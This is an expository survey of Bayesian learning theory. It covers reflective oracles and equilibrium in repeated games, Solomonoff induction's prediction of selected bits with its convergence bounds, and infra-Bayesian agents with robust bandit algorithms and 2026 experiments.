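Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist but gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues showed how to approximate one by listing all the questions and searching for a consistent set of answers. At stage k, the search tries rough answers to the first k questions, runs the programs those questions are about for k steps, and rejects any answers that the results contradict. If there is no acceptable way to extend the earlier answers, the search goes back and changes one of them. Each answer has only finitely many rough values, so the search eventually stops changing it.

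This makes the resulting oracle limit-computable, but it cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to calculate, without randomness, the oracle's answer about that program and then do the opposite.

### Why the mixture is back inside its class

A program can turn the oracle's answers into a forecast by repeatedly halving the range of possible probabilities, as the questioner did to extract the digits of Ω. If a program sometimes gets stuck, the oracle's answers assign the missing probability, so every program in the list yields a complete probability distribution.

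One can then build a mixture that dominates all these distributions, is itself in the class, and has forecasts that anyone with the oracle can compute. No oracle with fixed answers allows all of this. Kusum also proves that any hypothesis computed from the mixture's forecasts stays in the class, and uses this to study rules that cover only part of a stream.

Suppose someone tries Putnam's construction with the oracle. A contrarian program uses the oracle to check whether the mixture's forecast of a 1 is above one half, then outputs the less likely bit. This program is now one of the mixture's hypotheses, so the bound on squared error applies to it. Whenever the forecast differs from one half, the program is certain to output the less likely bit, and the squared error exceeds 1/4. If the program's weight is one in a million, the total expected error is at most about 14, so on average there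 are fewer than about 56 such rounds. In all other rounds the mixture forecasts exactly one half, and the oracle's random answer decides the bit.

A player can also use the oracle to choose between two actions with values between 0 and 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability one half plus half the difference between the values (first minus second). For values of 0.7 and 0.4, that probability is 0.65. The player asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half and takes the first action if the answer is yes. When the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is optimal. Leike and colleagues use this method to prove that the best strategy for a player with beliefs over the class is also in the class. The class includes every computable strategy, so it is far larger than the one for the prisoner's dilemma.

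### How the players come to equilibrium

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They gave a full solution, proving that Bayesian players who know the repeated game they are playing come close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to ties.

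Earlier theorems had suggested that this was impossible. John Nachbar showed that no class can meet all four of a set of plausible conditions in games of this kind. One condition requires that, for every strategy that randomises, the class include a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomising strategy has a reasonable chance of taking. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy in their class that violates this condition. In round t, it uses the oracle to find what the t-th program in the list would do, and takes the other action. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes an action in some round that this strategy would never take in that round.

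In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that if payoffs are altered by small random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players have no reason to randomise. In matching pennies, the players then either fail to predict each other or miss chances to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal, as their solution requires.

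Players who do not know the game may never reach an equilibrium, even if each player's prior includes the truth (a "grain of truth"). Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win them all. But each player's prior gives a high probability that any departure from routine will end all future rewards, so neither experiments.

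The remedy in both papers is Thompson sampling. A player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This makes players experiment enough for play to approach equilibrium in any computable game. *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage* calls reflective oracles significant progress because they show that the problem is not inherently unsolvable. But it says a tamer form of exploration would be preferable, since Thompson sampling sacrifices a great deal before it converges.

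A later paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), uses an oracle that directly answers questions about its own universal predictor instead of about arbitrary programs. It shows that both kinds of oracle solve a version of the grain of truth problem for embedded agents, which are themselves part of the world they predict.

### What stays idealised

Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical. Programs can approximate a suitable oracle, but nobody can tell how long an approximation must run before its answers are reliable. A player who stops it after a fixed time is using a computable forecaster, which Putnam's construction can defeat.

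The class still leaves out some sequences. Someone with a halting oracle could calculate a limit-computable reflective oracle's answers, work out the mixture's forecasts and build a sequence to defeat them. The class also leaves out the black box from Dai's story, because the limit-computable reflective oracle cannot reproduce the box's answers. Kusum proves a weaker guarantee that holds on every sequence, including these. If the forecasts keep falling between, say, 60 and 70 percent, the long-run share of 1s on those occasions also lies in that range, provided that forecasts near the edges of the range count for less.

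Wyeth and colleagues find it hardest to justify the assumption that all the players use the same oracle. The rules for a reflective oracle do not always determine its answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Whichever answer the oracle gives will be correct. Two players with different oracles could therefore each be consistent and still expect opposite things, like drivers from countries that drive on different sides of the road. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model of people from a common culture, or of the parts of a single mind.

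## A simple rule inside an unpredictable stream

A fair coin makes a forecaster wrong half the time, just as an opponent can. The Solomonoff mixture handles purely random streams well, but its behavior is harder to determine when some bits look like coin tosses and the others follow a simple rule.

### Deterministic programs facing a fair coin

Suppose a learner's class contains 1,024 programs, each printing one fixed sequence of bits, and all have the same prior. The learner then watches a fair coin. Each toss contradicts about half of the remaining programs, so about one is left after ten tosses. The chance that any program matches the first 20 tosses is at most 1,024/2^20, or about 0.1 percent. Once every program has been contradicted, every likelihood is zero, and so is P(x), the denominator in Bayes' rule. The posterior is then 0/0, which is undefined.

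*Solomonoff induction on a random string*, a forum question, raises the worry that Solomonoff's theory has a similar flaw. The replies persuaded the questioner that it does not, because programs that print a 1 next and programs that print a 0 next end up with equal weight.

The data never rule out every program in the mixture, because some programs store the data. Suppose a 20-bit instruction tells the machine to print whatever follows it. A program that stores n tosses this way has n + 20 bits and a weight of 2^(−(n+20)). The two ways to lengthen the stored text by one bit have equal weight, so together these programs forecast even odds for the next toss.

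The same instruction can also work as a hypothesis about chance. If its input is a series of fair coin tosses, its output is too, so it defines the fair-coin distribution. This hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−20) and gives any record of n tosses a probability of 2^(−n). The product is again 2^(−(n+20)), because storing a toss takes one bit, which halves the weight, and forecasting it at one half halves the probability.

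*A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that a machine's random input can come from any computable source, not just a fair coin, provided that the source gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Machines fed from such a source produce every semicomputable semimeasure.

A coin can still fall outside the class if its bias is an uncomputable number r. *Two questions about Solomonoff induction* asks whether the mixture's forecasts would converge to r. One reply points out that the mixture includes Laplace's rule, which learns any bias. The rule's extra loss against a forecaster who knows r grows by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles, contrary to the reply's guess that it is finite. The total is only about nine bits after a million tosses of a nearly fair coin, so the mixture's average error still shrinks towards zero.

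### Two devices that print the same digits

Suppose a learner sees the binary digits of Ω, the halting probability, with each digit repeated once. If the digits began 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, the stream would begin 00 11 00 00 11. No program can print this stream, but every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that any child would quickly learn such a pattern.

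A practical example is a program that sees pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by the correct label. A fairly simple rule may connect the pictures to their labels even if the process that generates the pictures is complex or uncomputable.

If someone tosses a fair coin for each odd bit and copies the result into the next even bit, the process is computable, so the ordinary convergence theorem applies. The forecasts of the even bits then tend to certainty with probability one. But the digits of Ω are one particular sequence, and a guarantee that holds with probability one can fail for particular sequences. The theorem also does not cover the process that prints those digits, because that process has a prior of zero.

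The regret bound also does not guarantee that the mixture learns to predict the even-numbered bits. A simple computable rule gives each odd-numbered bit a 50% chance of being 1, then predicts that the next bit will match it, so its loss is one bit per pair. The mixture's total loss can exceed the rule's by only a fixed amount, but this does not limit its loss on the even-numbered bits alone, because the mixture could make up for that loss by doing better than the rule on the odd-numbered ones.

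cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, first wrote that the mixture learns any computable regularity. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of learning, asked for a proof, and cousin_it withdrew the claim after finding a small learner that fails in just this way. It has two hypotheses with equal priors:

- A: every even bit is 0, and the odd bits are fair coin tosses.
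- B: every odd bit is 0, and the even bits are fair coin tosses.

Suppose that every bit is in fact 0. The first bit raises the probability of B to 2/3, because B was certain of it and A gave it one half. The second bit makes A and B equal again. When an even bit is due, the learner's forecast of a 0 is therefore always

1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3

This never improves as the stream gets longer. But the learner loses one bit per pair, the same as A, so its regret against A is zero.

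Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who took part in the discussion, described how a single extra hypothesis could spoil a mixture's forecasts. Suppose every even bit is 1, the odd bits are uncomputable, and the mixture includes an uncomputable hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly. On each odd bit, this hypothesis gains about one bit over a program that does no better than chance. After it has built up a lead, it gives the next even bit a 90 percent chance of being 0. It loses 3.3 bits by doing so, recovers them over the next four odd bits, and can then do the same again. Garrabrant concluded that if the Solomonoff mixture does learn such rules, it must be because of which hypotheses the class contains, not how the mixture combines them.

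### Normalised and unnormalised forecasts

Experts had tried for six years to find out whether the mixture learns rules like the copying rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found that the answer depends on what one does with the probability that M loses when programs get stuck. After a string x, the unnormalised forecast of a bit b is M(xb)/M(x), which reserves some probability for the stream ending. The normalised forecast rules out an ending:

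M(xb) / ( M(x0) + M(x1) )

If the unnormalised forecasts are 0.6 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 0, the normalised ones are about 0.86 and 0.14.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the unnormalised forecasts can fail on a stream of repeated bits. They first look for a string after which the mixture gives almost all its probability to the stream ending. They choose a number n and follow the mixture's estimates as they rise. Whenever the estimate for the string followed by one bit passes 2^(−n), they extend the string with the other bit. Each step gives up at least 2^(−n) of the total probability, so the process must stop. No extension of the resulting string z has a probability above 2^(−n).

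But z has a short description, this procedure plus the number n, so its probability is at least 1/n², up to a constant factor. For n = 30, the forecast probability that any bit will follow z is at most about two in a million, up to a constant factor. Joining such strings for larger and larger n and writing every bit twice gives a stream that obeys the copying rule. On this stream, the unnormalised forecast of the correct even bit infinitely often falls below some fixed number less than 1.

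A learner that uses the normalised forecasts does learn the rule. The theorem covers any program that always finishes its calculation and, at each point in a stream, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the program makes infinitely many predictions and all are right, the normalised forecasts of those bits tend to certainty, whatever the other bits are.

The proof considers a string that first breaks the rule at its last bit. A program can check each bit against the rule and halt at the first violation, so it needs no extra information about where the string ends. This makes M's probability for the string comparable to the probability that a universal machine, run on coin tosses, prints exactly that string and halts. Replacing the last bit with the correct one changes this second probability by at most a constant factor. But along any infinite stream, the probability of printing exactly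 the first n bits and halting becomes negligible compared with M's probability for those bits as n grows. M's predicted probability of the wrong bit therefore goes to zero.

Lattimore and colleagues took that last step from an unpublished 2010 result by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky. They also extended the theorem to rules that finish on the actual stream but might run forever on others. For example, if a stream lists programs that halt, each followed by the first bit of its output, a rule can run each program to predict that bit.

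They suspect that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by running forever. In the sequence that marks each program 1 if it halts and 0 if it doesn't, such a rule could correctly predict every 1 by running the program until it stops. It could not also announce that it was abstaining on every 0, because that would solve the halting problem.

Kosoy also pointed out that the theorem covers only the prediction of the second of two equal bits, after the learner has seen everything before it. It does not show that the mixture gives the two bits the same probability before either appears. For the two devices, the learner will come to predict the second device's digit from the first's, but nobody has proved that its forecasts made before it sees either digit will agree.

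### How quickly the errors shrink

The 2011 theorem gives no rate of convergence. Errors can tend to zero while their sum grows without limit, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose squares sum to only about 1.64. For a computable sequence with a k-bit description, the mixture's errors over all bits add up to at most about k · ln 2. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether a similar bound holds for the bits that a rule fixes.

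Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that it does not. There is a stream of repeated bits on which the normalised errors at the even positions have an infinite sum. For infinitely many lengths N, the sum over the first N bits is at least a constant times

log N / log log N

This grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the expression is about 4.6 for a million bits and 7.5 for a trillion.

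They also proved that the sum of the errors, each raised to any fixed power γ greater than 1, is finite on every stream that obeys the rule. The table gives their bounds, with γ = 2 for the squared errors, and omits constant factors and small added terms. In each row, k is the length in bits of the program for the sequence, rule or classifier.

| What the learner predicts | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors |
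|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a computable sequence | at most k · ln 2 | at most k · ln 2 |
| Bits fixed by a computable rule | can be infinite | at most k^4 · 2^(2k) |
| Labels from a classifier with a set time limit | can be infinite | at most k^3 · (log k)^4 |
| Labels, when the mixture does not have to predict the inputs | at most k · ln 2 | at most k · ln 2 |

For a rule with a 100-bit program, the general bound on squared errors is about 10^68, which is useless in practice. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound that grows only as a power of k is possible. For a 100-bit classifier, their bound is about two billion, again up to a constant that depends on the time limit.

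The last row uses a version of the mixture that receives the inputs without assigning them probabilities, as with the queries to the aliens' box. Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate the difference with a classifier that tells black-and-white films from colour ones. The classifier is simple, but any realistic distribution over films would be very complex. A mixture that treats the films as part of the stream has to predict them too, so it learns more slowly.

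Their proofs use a game. Bob has one unit of probability to send down a branching tree of strings, and Alice has one unit of weight to place on the strings. The error at each string is Alice's weight divided by Bob's probability, and Alice wins if the errors along some path add up to more than a set limit. Bob can add probability but never remove it, because a program can approach the mixture's probabilities only from below.

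When the limit is 1, Alice can win in two moves. She first puts a weight of 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. To keep the sum within the limit, Bob must send at least half of the probability to 0. If he sends more, less than half is left for the string 1, and Alice puts her remaining weight of 1/2 there, for an error above 1. If he sends exactly half, all of it must go on to 00, so 01 can never receive more than half. Alice then puts her remaining weight on 01, and the errors at 0 and 01 add up to at least 1/4 + 1, even if Bob later sends all his remaining probability through 0.

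If Bob had known Alice's moves in advance, he could have kept the sum within 1. Alice can exceed any limit by nesting her trick inside itself, but the depth of the tree she needs grows exponentially with the limit. The sum of errors therefore grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the stream's length. When γ is greater than 1, Bob has a strategy that keeps the sum finite. That strategy also yields a proof of the unpublished result that Lattimore and colleagues relied on.

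### Expecting the sun to fail some day

Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply their result to an old problem about induction: if the sun has risen every morning so far, how probable is it that it always will? If each sunrise is written as a 0, the mixture's probability for a string of N zeros falls as N grows, but never below the positive probability of an endless run of zeros. The probability that the sun will always rise, given N sunrises, therefore tends to 1.

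Suppose the learner also receives one bit a day from a black box with no stated connection to the sun. The even bits record the sunrises and are all 0, while the box supplies the odd bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some outputs of the box, the probability the learner gives to a sunrise each day tends to 1, but the product of these probabilities over all future days is zero. Together, the forecasts therefore imply that the sun will eventually fail to rise.

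This can happen if the learner's probability of no sunrise shrinks too slowly from day to day. Suppose it is 1/t on day t. From day 1,000 on, it is never more than 0.1 percent, but the chance that the sun rises every day from then until day 1,000,000 is also only about 0.1 percent, and this chance keeps falling towards zero as the period gets longer. If the probability of no sunrise on day t were 1/t² instead, the chance that the sun rises every day from day 1,000 on, forever, would be 99.9 percent.

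The product is conditional on the box's future output, which a learner on day 1,000 does not know. Bauwens and Kuznetsov suggest that an ordinary expectation of disaster would require a pessimist who believes the box will print exactly the bits that maximise future fear.

They call an output "fearful" if it makes an eventual catastrophe certain in this sense. Every fearful sequence is uncomputable, and under any computable probability distribution the fearful sequences together have probability zero, so a box that tosses coins or follows any other computable random process will almost surely not produce one. The learner can also avoid the problem by using the version of the mixture that does not predict the box. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that this is not always possible, for instance if there are several possible catastrophes and what counts as one depends on bits the learner must also predict.

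### Models that leave some forecasts open

The copying rule is an incomplete hypothesis because it fixes the forecasts for the even bits but not for the odd ones. Kusum studies a broader class of incomplete models, which set a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a 1 at each point in the stream. The bounds are both 0 or both 1 when the model fixes a bit, and they are 0 and 1 when it leaves the bit open. A model can also require each even bit to repeat the previous bit with a probability of at least 80 percent.

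Kusum's theorem is about the mixture built with a reflective oracle, which lets programs ask about the behaviour of programs that use the same oracle. Let d be the distance from the mixture's forecast to the range that the model allows, or zero if the forecast is inside it. If the true process respects the bounds, the expected sum of d² over the whole stream is at most

(K + C) · ln 2 / 2

where K is the length of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant. The process can be uncomputable in every other way. If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,466.

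The proof constructs a rival that uses the mixture's forecast when that forecast is within the bounds and the nearest bound otherwise. Whenever the mixture's forecast is outside the bounds, this correction lowers the expected log loss by at least 2d². A program with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts and therefore the rival's, so the rival is in the class. Dominance then limits the rival's total advantage over the mixture to K + C bits.

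cousin_it's learner fails because its class contains no such rival. Its forecasts of a 0 are 3/4 for odd bits and 2/3 for even ones. Correcting the even forecasts to 1 would reduce the loss from 1 bit per pair to about 0.42, but neither A nor B makes those forecasts. The ordinary Solomonoff class has a similar gap, because a rival that copies some of the mixture's forecasts may not be semicomputable.

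When a rule fixes some bits outright, the rival gives each of them probability one and copies the mixture on all the others. Its advantage is then exactly the mixture's log loss on the fixed bits, which is at most K + C bits on every stream that obeys the rule. The sum of the plain errors on those bits is therefore also finite. So no black box can make the reflective mixture's forecasts imply that the sun will fail. The ordinary mixture has this guarantee only if it does not have to predict the box.

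Kosoy had already shown in 2017 how to construct a forecaster that converges to the constraints of every true model in a countable collection of incomplete models. Kusum's result is narrower, but it applies to the universal mixture itself and bounds the total error. Kusum also extends it to events that span several bits, such as "at least two of the next five bits will be 1". The bound for an event spanning m bits is about m times as large.

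The theorem also covers rules that fix a probability instead of a bit. *Two questions about Solomonoff induction* describes a stream in which the odd bits are fair coin tosses and an adversary chooses each even bit by an uncomputable method, after seeing all the earlier bits. The reflective mixture's forecasts of the coin tosses converge to one half with probability one. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the ordinary normalised mixture also learns computable rules that involve chance, and Kusum's theorem does not answer that question.

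## An environment with no fixed probabilities

A forecaster can give a range for a bit's probability instead of a single number. An agent that has to act must also compare actions whose payoffs depend on what the range leaves undetermined.

A learner can use Laplace's rule to learn a coin's fixed bias, but not to predict the next chance of heads for the earlier coin. That chance varies lawlessly between 50 and 75 percent, and past tosses give no information about where in that range it will fall next. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, to distinguish it from known odds like those of a roulette wheel.

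### Choosing by the worst case

Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each press gives a reward of one unit or nothing. Button A has a known 45 percent chance of giving the reward. Button B's chance varies between 30 and 80 percent without following any rule.

| Button | Lowest expected payoff | Average under an even prior | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

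A Bayesian agent first needs a prior over B's chance. An even prior over the range makes B worth 0.55, so the agent presses B. A prior with an average below 0.45 would make it press A. The description of the machine gives no reason to choose one prior over the other.

Alternatively, the agent can use the whole set of distributions that fit the description as its belief. This is called a credal set. It gives its members no weights and contains every mixture of them. The worst-case rule, or maximin, values each action by its lowest expected payoff across the set, then picks the action with the highest value. Here that is A, which earns about 450 units in 1,000 presses. Button B could earn anything from about 300 to 800, so the agent may earn up to 350 units less by choosing A.

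Beliefs of this kind have a long history, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set". The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

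*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example in which any single prior leads to a loss. Omega, an excellent predictor, asks Bob one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a yes. Bob can decline to answer, or bet on an answer and win $1.10 if it is right or lose $1 if it is wrong. He assumes that the bet cannot influence the answer. Under any single distribution, "yes" or "no" has a probability of at least one half, so Bob expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on the likelier answer, and he bets. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.

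Ingrid uses a credal set, which leaves open how Omega picks the question. Whatever answers she plans, the set includes a distribution in which Omega picks a question she will get wrong, so she declines. She could do even better by tossing a coin that Omega cannot foresee, earning 5 cents per round on average.

### Hypotheses that describe part of a world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning for agents with such beliefs. It extends Kosoy's earlier work on incomplete models from forecasting to action.

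An ordinary hypothesis gives each action one distribution over outcomes, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives each action a set of distributions, called a credal set. The set is narrow where the hypothesis makes precise predictions and contains every distribution where it makes none. A complete hypothesis can therefore predict that touching a hot stove burns without predicting anything about the weather. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. But the people around it may react to its earlier actions in ways that are hard to predict, so the hypothesis gives only a set of distributions for their behaviour.

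The agent can still have an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. If w(h) is the weight of hypothesis h, the value of an action a in a single decision is

Σ w(h) · (lowest expected payoff of a under h)

The agent thus averages between hypotheses and assumes the worst within each one.

### How the agent updates

To update a credal set, an agent must do more than delete the distributions that the evidence contradicts. Suppose a light turns red or green. After green the agent receives a fixed payoff, and after red it must go left or right. It considers two possible worlds without assigning probabilities to them.

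| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of red | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Payoff after green | 10 | 5 |
| Payoff for left after red | 10 | 3 |
| Payoff for right after red | 2 | 8 |

Before the light comes on, the plan "go left if it is red" is worth 10 in World 1 and 3.4 in World 2. The plan "go right if it is red" is worth 6 and 7.4. Going right has the better worst case, 6 against 3.4. But if the agent sees red and then compares only the payoffs still possible, left has a worst case of 3 and right has a worst case of 2, so the agent would abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected had happened.

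The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal in three steps:

1. In each world, keep only the outcomes that fit the observation, with their original probabilities. Red keeps a weight of 0.5 in World 1 and 0.8 in World 2.
2. Add a fixed sum for what the excluded outcomes would have contributed. This is 0.5 · 10 = 5 in World 1 and 0.2 · 5 = 1 in World 2.
3. Value each action by its weighted payoff plus the fixed sum, and take the lower result. Left gives 10 and 3.4, and right gives 6 and 7.4, so the agent goes right.

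Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the belief as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution, λ its weight and b the fixed sum. If L is 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the payoff, the update is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

A final rescaling gives a guaranteed payoff of 0 the value 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 the value 1, and keeps the ranking of the actions. If the belief contains only one distribution, the fixed sum is the same for every action and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

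The agent counts payoffs from a green light that never came on so that it carries out the plan it would have chosen at the start, a property called dynamic consistency. Guarantees about learning also concern the plan's value as assessed from the start.

### Regret against a guaranteed payoff

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set, and the learner does not know which hypothesis is true. Each time the learner chooses an arm, an adversary can pick any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis gives that arm.

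Let V be the best payoff per round that a learner could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Its regret over T rounds is

T · V − (expected total payoff)

For the two buttons, V is 0.45. A learner that always presses A has no regret in this sense, even if B would have given a reward 80 percent of the time.

The benchmark becomes more demanding when the class contains more precise hypotheses, because several can be true of the same environment. Suppose B's chance always stays between 70 and 80 percent, and the class includes a hypothesis with that range. That hypothesis guarantees 0.7 per round, so a learner with low regret must discover that B is better. As Appel and Kosoy note, a learner with low regret for every hypothesis earns on average at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

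*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that a simple strategy achieves this when there are finitely many arms. The learner usually pulls the arm with the best average reward so far, and keeps trying the others forever, but less and less often. In the long run, the arm with the best guarantee averages at least V whatever the adversary does, so the adversary can draw the learner to another arm only by giving that arm an average reward at least as high.

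The best fixed action in hindsight would be a stricter benchmark. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because, in some problems where each round is an episode of several steps, regret against it must grow exponentially with the episode's length.

They prove two bounds that grow like √T, so the average regret per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The first covers robust bandits with linear rewards and constraints, where the bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class. An earlier bound grew with the square of the dimension. The second covers learning over T episodes, each with H steps, in an environment with S states and A actions:

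H · √(S³ · A · T)

The previous bound was H² · (S · A · T²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷ · A / H⁶. With ten steps, ten states and four actions, that threshold is 40 episodes, but with 100 states it is 400 million.

The algorithm has one part that estimates what each action will lead to and another that chooses the action. The estimator works like a prediction market, because averaging past outcomes can leave its estimates too optimistic forever. The part that chooses actions balances immediate payoff against information that could distinguish the hypotheses. A vague hypothesis is hard to rule out, because any data that fit a narrower credal set also fit a wider one that contains it.

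### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set of distributions, it matched a Bayesian agent exactly in four two-armed bandits.

In their next test, one arm pays with a probability between 30 and 70 percent and the other with a probability between 40 and 80 percent, and both probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. This can fall short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per round, while always pulling the first arm can fall short by 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in this test were certain of one exact pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge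 that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have picked the second arm.

Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave a second, open box alone. The agent made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy. It had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule rather than its ability to learn.

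The "trap bandit" does involve learning, because the agent does not know which of two arms gives a reward 70 percent of the time and which does 30 percent of the time. In risky worlds, the 70 percent arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 units. The reported results are consistent with a 1 percent chance per pull, over runs of 100 pulls. The Bayesian agent assigns the risky worlds a prior probability and pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to safe and risky worlds, but it has an ordinary prior over which arm is which. Regret here is the loss compared with the best policy for the actual world.

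| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes for the Bayesian agent. But the Bayesian agent's class contains both safe and risky worlds, so the disaster comes from a bad weight rather than a missing hypothesis, and a moderate prior would have prevented it. Once the agent knows which arm is better, that arm is worth 0.7 in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, so a Bayesian who gives the risky worlds more than 4 percent probability will choose the other arm.

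### How cautious the agent has to be

In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6 out of a possible 40. It pulls the worse arm in about 99 of 100 rounds, even though it has learned which arm is better.

A danger that no action can reduce, such as a meteor strike, does not influence the agent's choice, so worst-case reasoning does not have this effect everywhere. Suppose the agent assigns 95 percent probability to the description of the two-button machine and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything may happen. Under the second hypothesis, both buttons have a worst case of zero. Button A is now worth 0.4275 and B 0.285, so A is still the better choice.

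The trap is different because the danger depends on the agent's action. The agent could assign weights to the safe and risky worlds, but in this problem that would make it the Bayesian agent, which a bad weight can ruin. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to assume the worst only about what the agent cannot learn. The type of world is fixed throughout a run, so the agent could in principle learn it, though it might lose 1,000 units by doing so. *Performance guarantees* points out that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory accounts well for mistakes an agent cannot undo.

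### Which robust bandits a computer can solve

Appel and Kosoy's bounds limit how much an agent loses while learning, but not how long it takes to compute each choice. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a family of robust bandits for which both the loss and the computing time are manageable. The arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, possibly in many dimensions, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the arm to the average outcome. The adversary can choose any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies the true equations.

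The learner maintains an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, containing the combinations of arm and outcome that it has learned to expect. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, but gives less weight to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It pulls the arm with the best score until the average outcome is too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to include the new direction. The number of enlargements grows only like log T, because each one increases the volume by at least 41 percent.

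If λ sets how strongly the score discounts outcomes outside the ellipsoid, each period between enlargements adds about λ to the regret, and each round adds a further 1/λ or so. The total is about

λ · log T + T/λ

Setting λ to √T makes this grow like √T, apart from logarithms. No learner can do much better, because the family includes ordinary linear bandits, where regret must grow at least as fast as √T. Kosoy and Pathak's first method had a bound of T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T. For a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

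Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions). The possible probabilities for a finite list of outcomes form this shape, so this hard case is an ordinary one. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations take a slightly more complex form. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

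This difficulty doesn't arise with finitely many arms, because Exp3, an older and fast algorithm, handles that case. But its regret bound grows with the number of arms, so it is of little use when there are very many arms.

### Which credal sets the class needs

A regret bound constrains only the total payoff, so an agent whose environment is better than the worst case can lose some of the extra payoff through bad choices and still satisfy the bound. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and expects the worst from everything else. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, it is doing so much better than its guarantee that it could touch the stove and still satisfy the bound.

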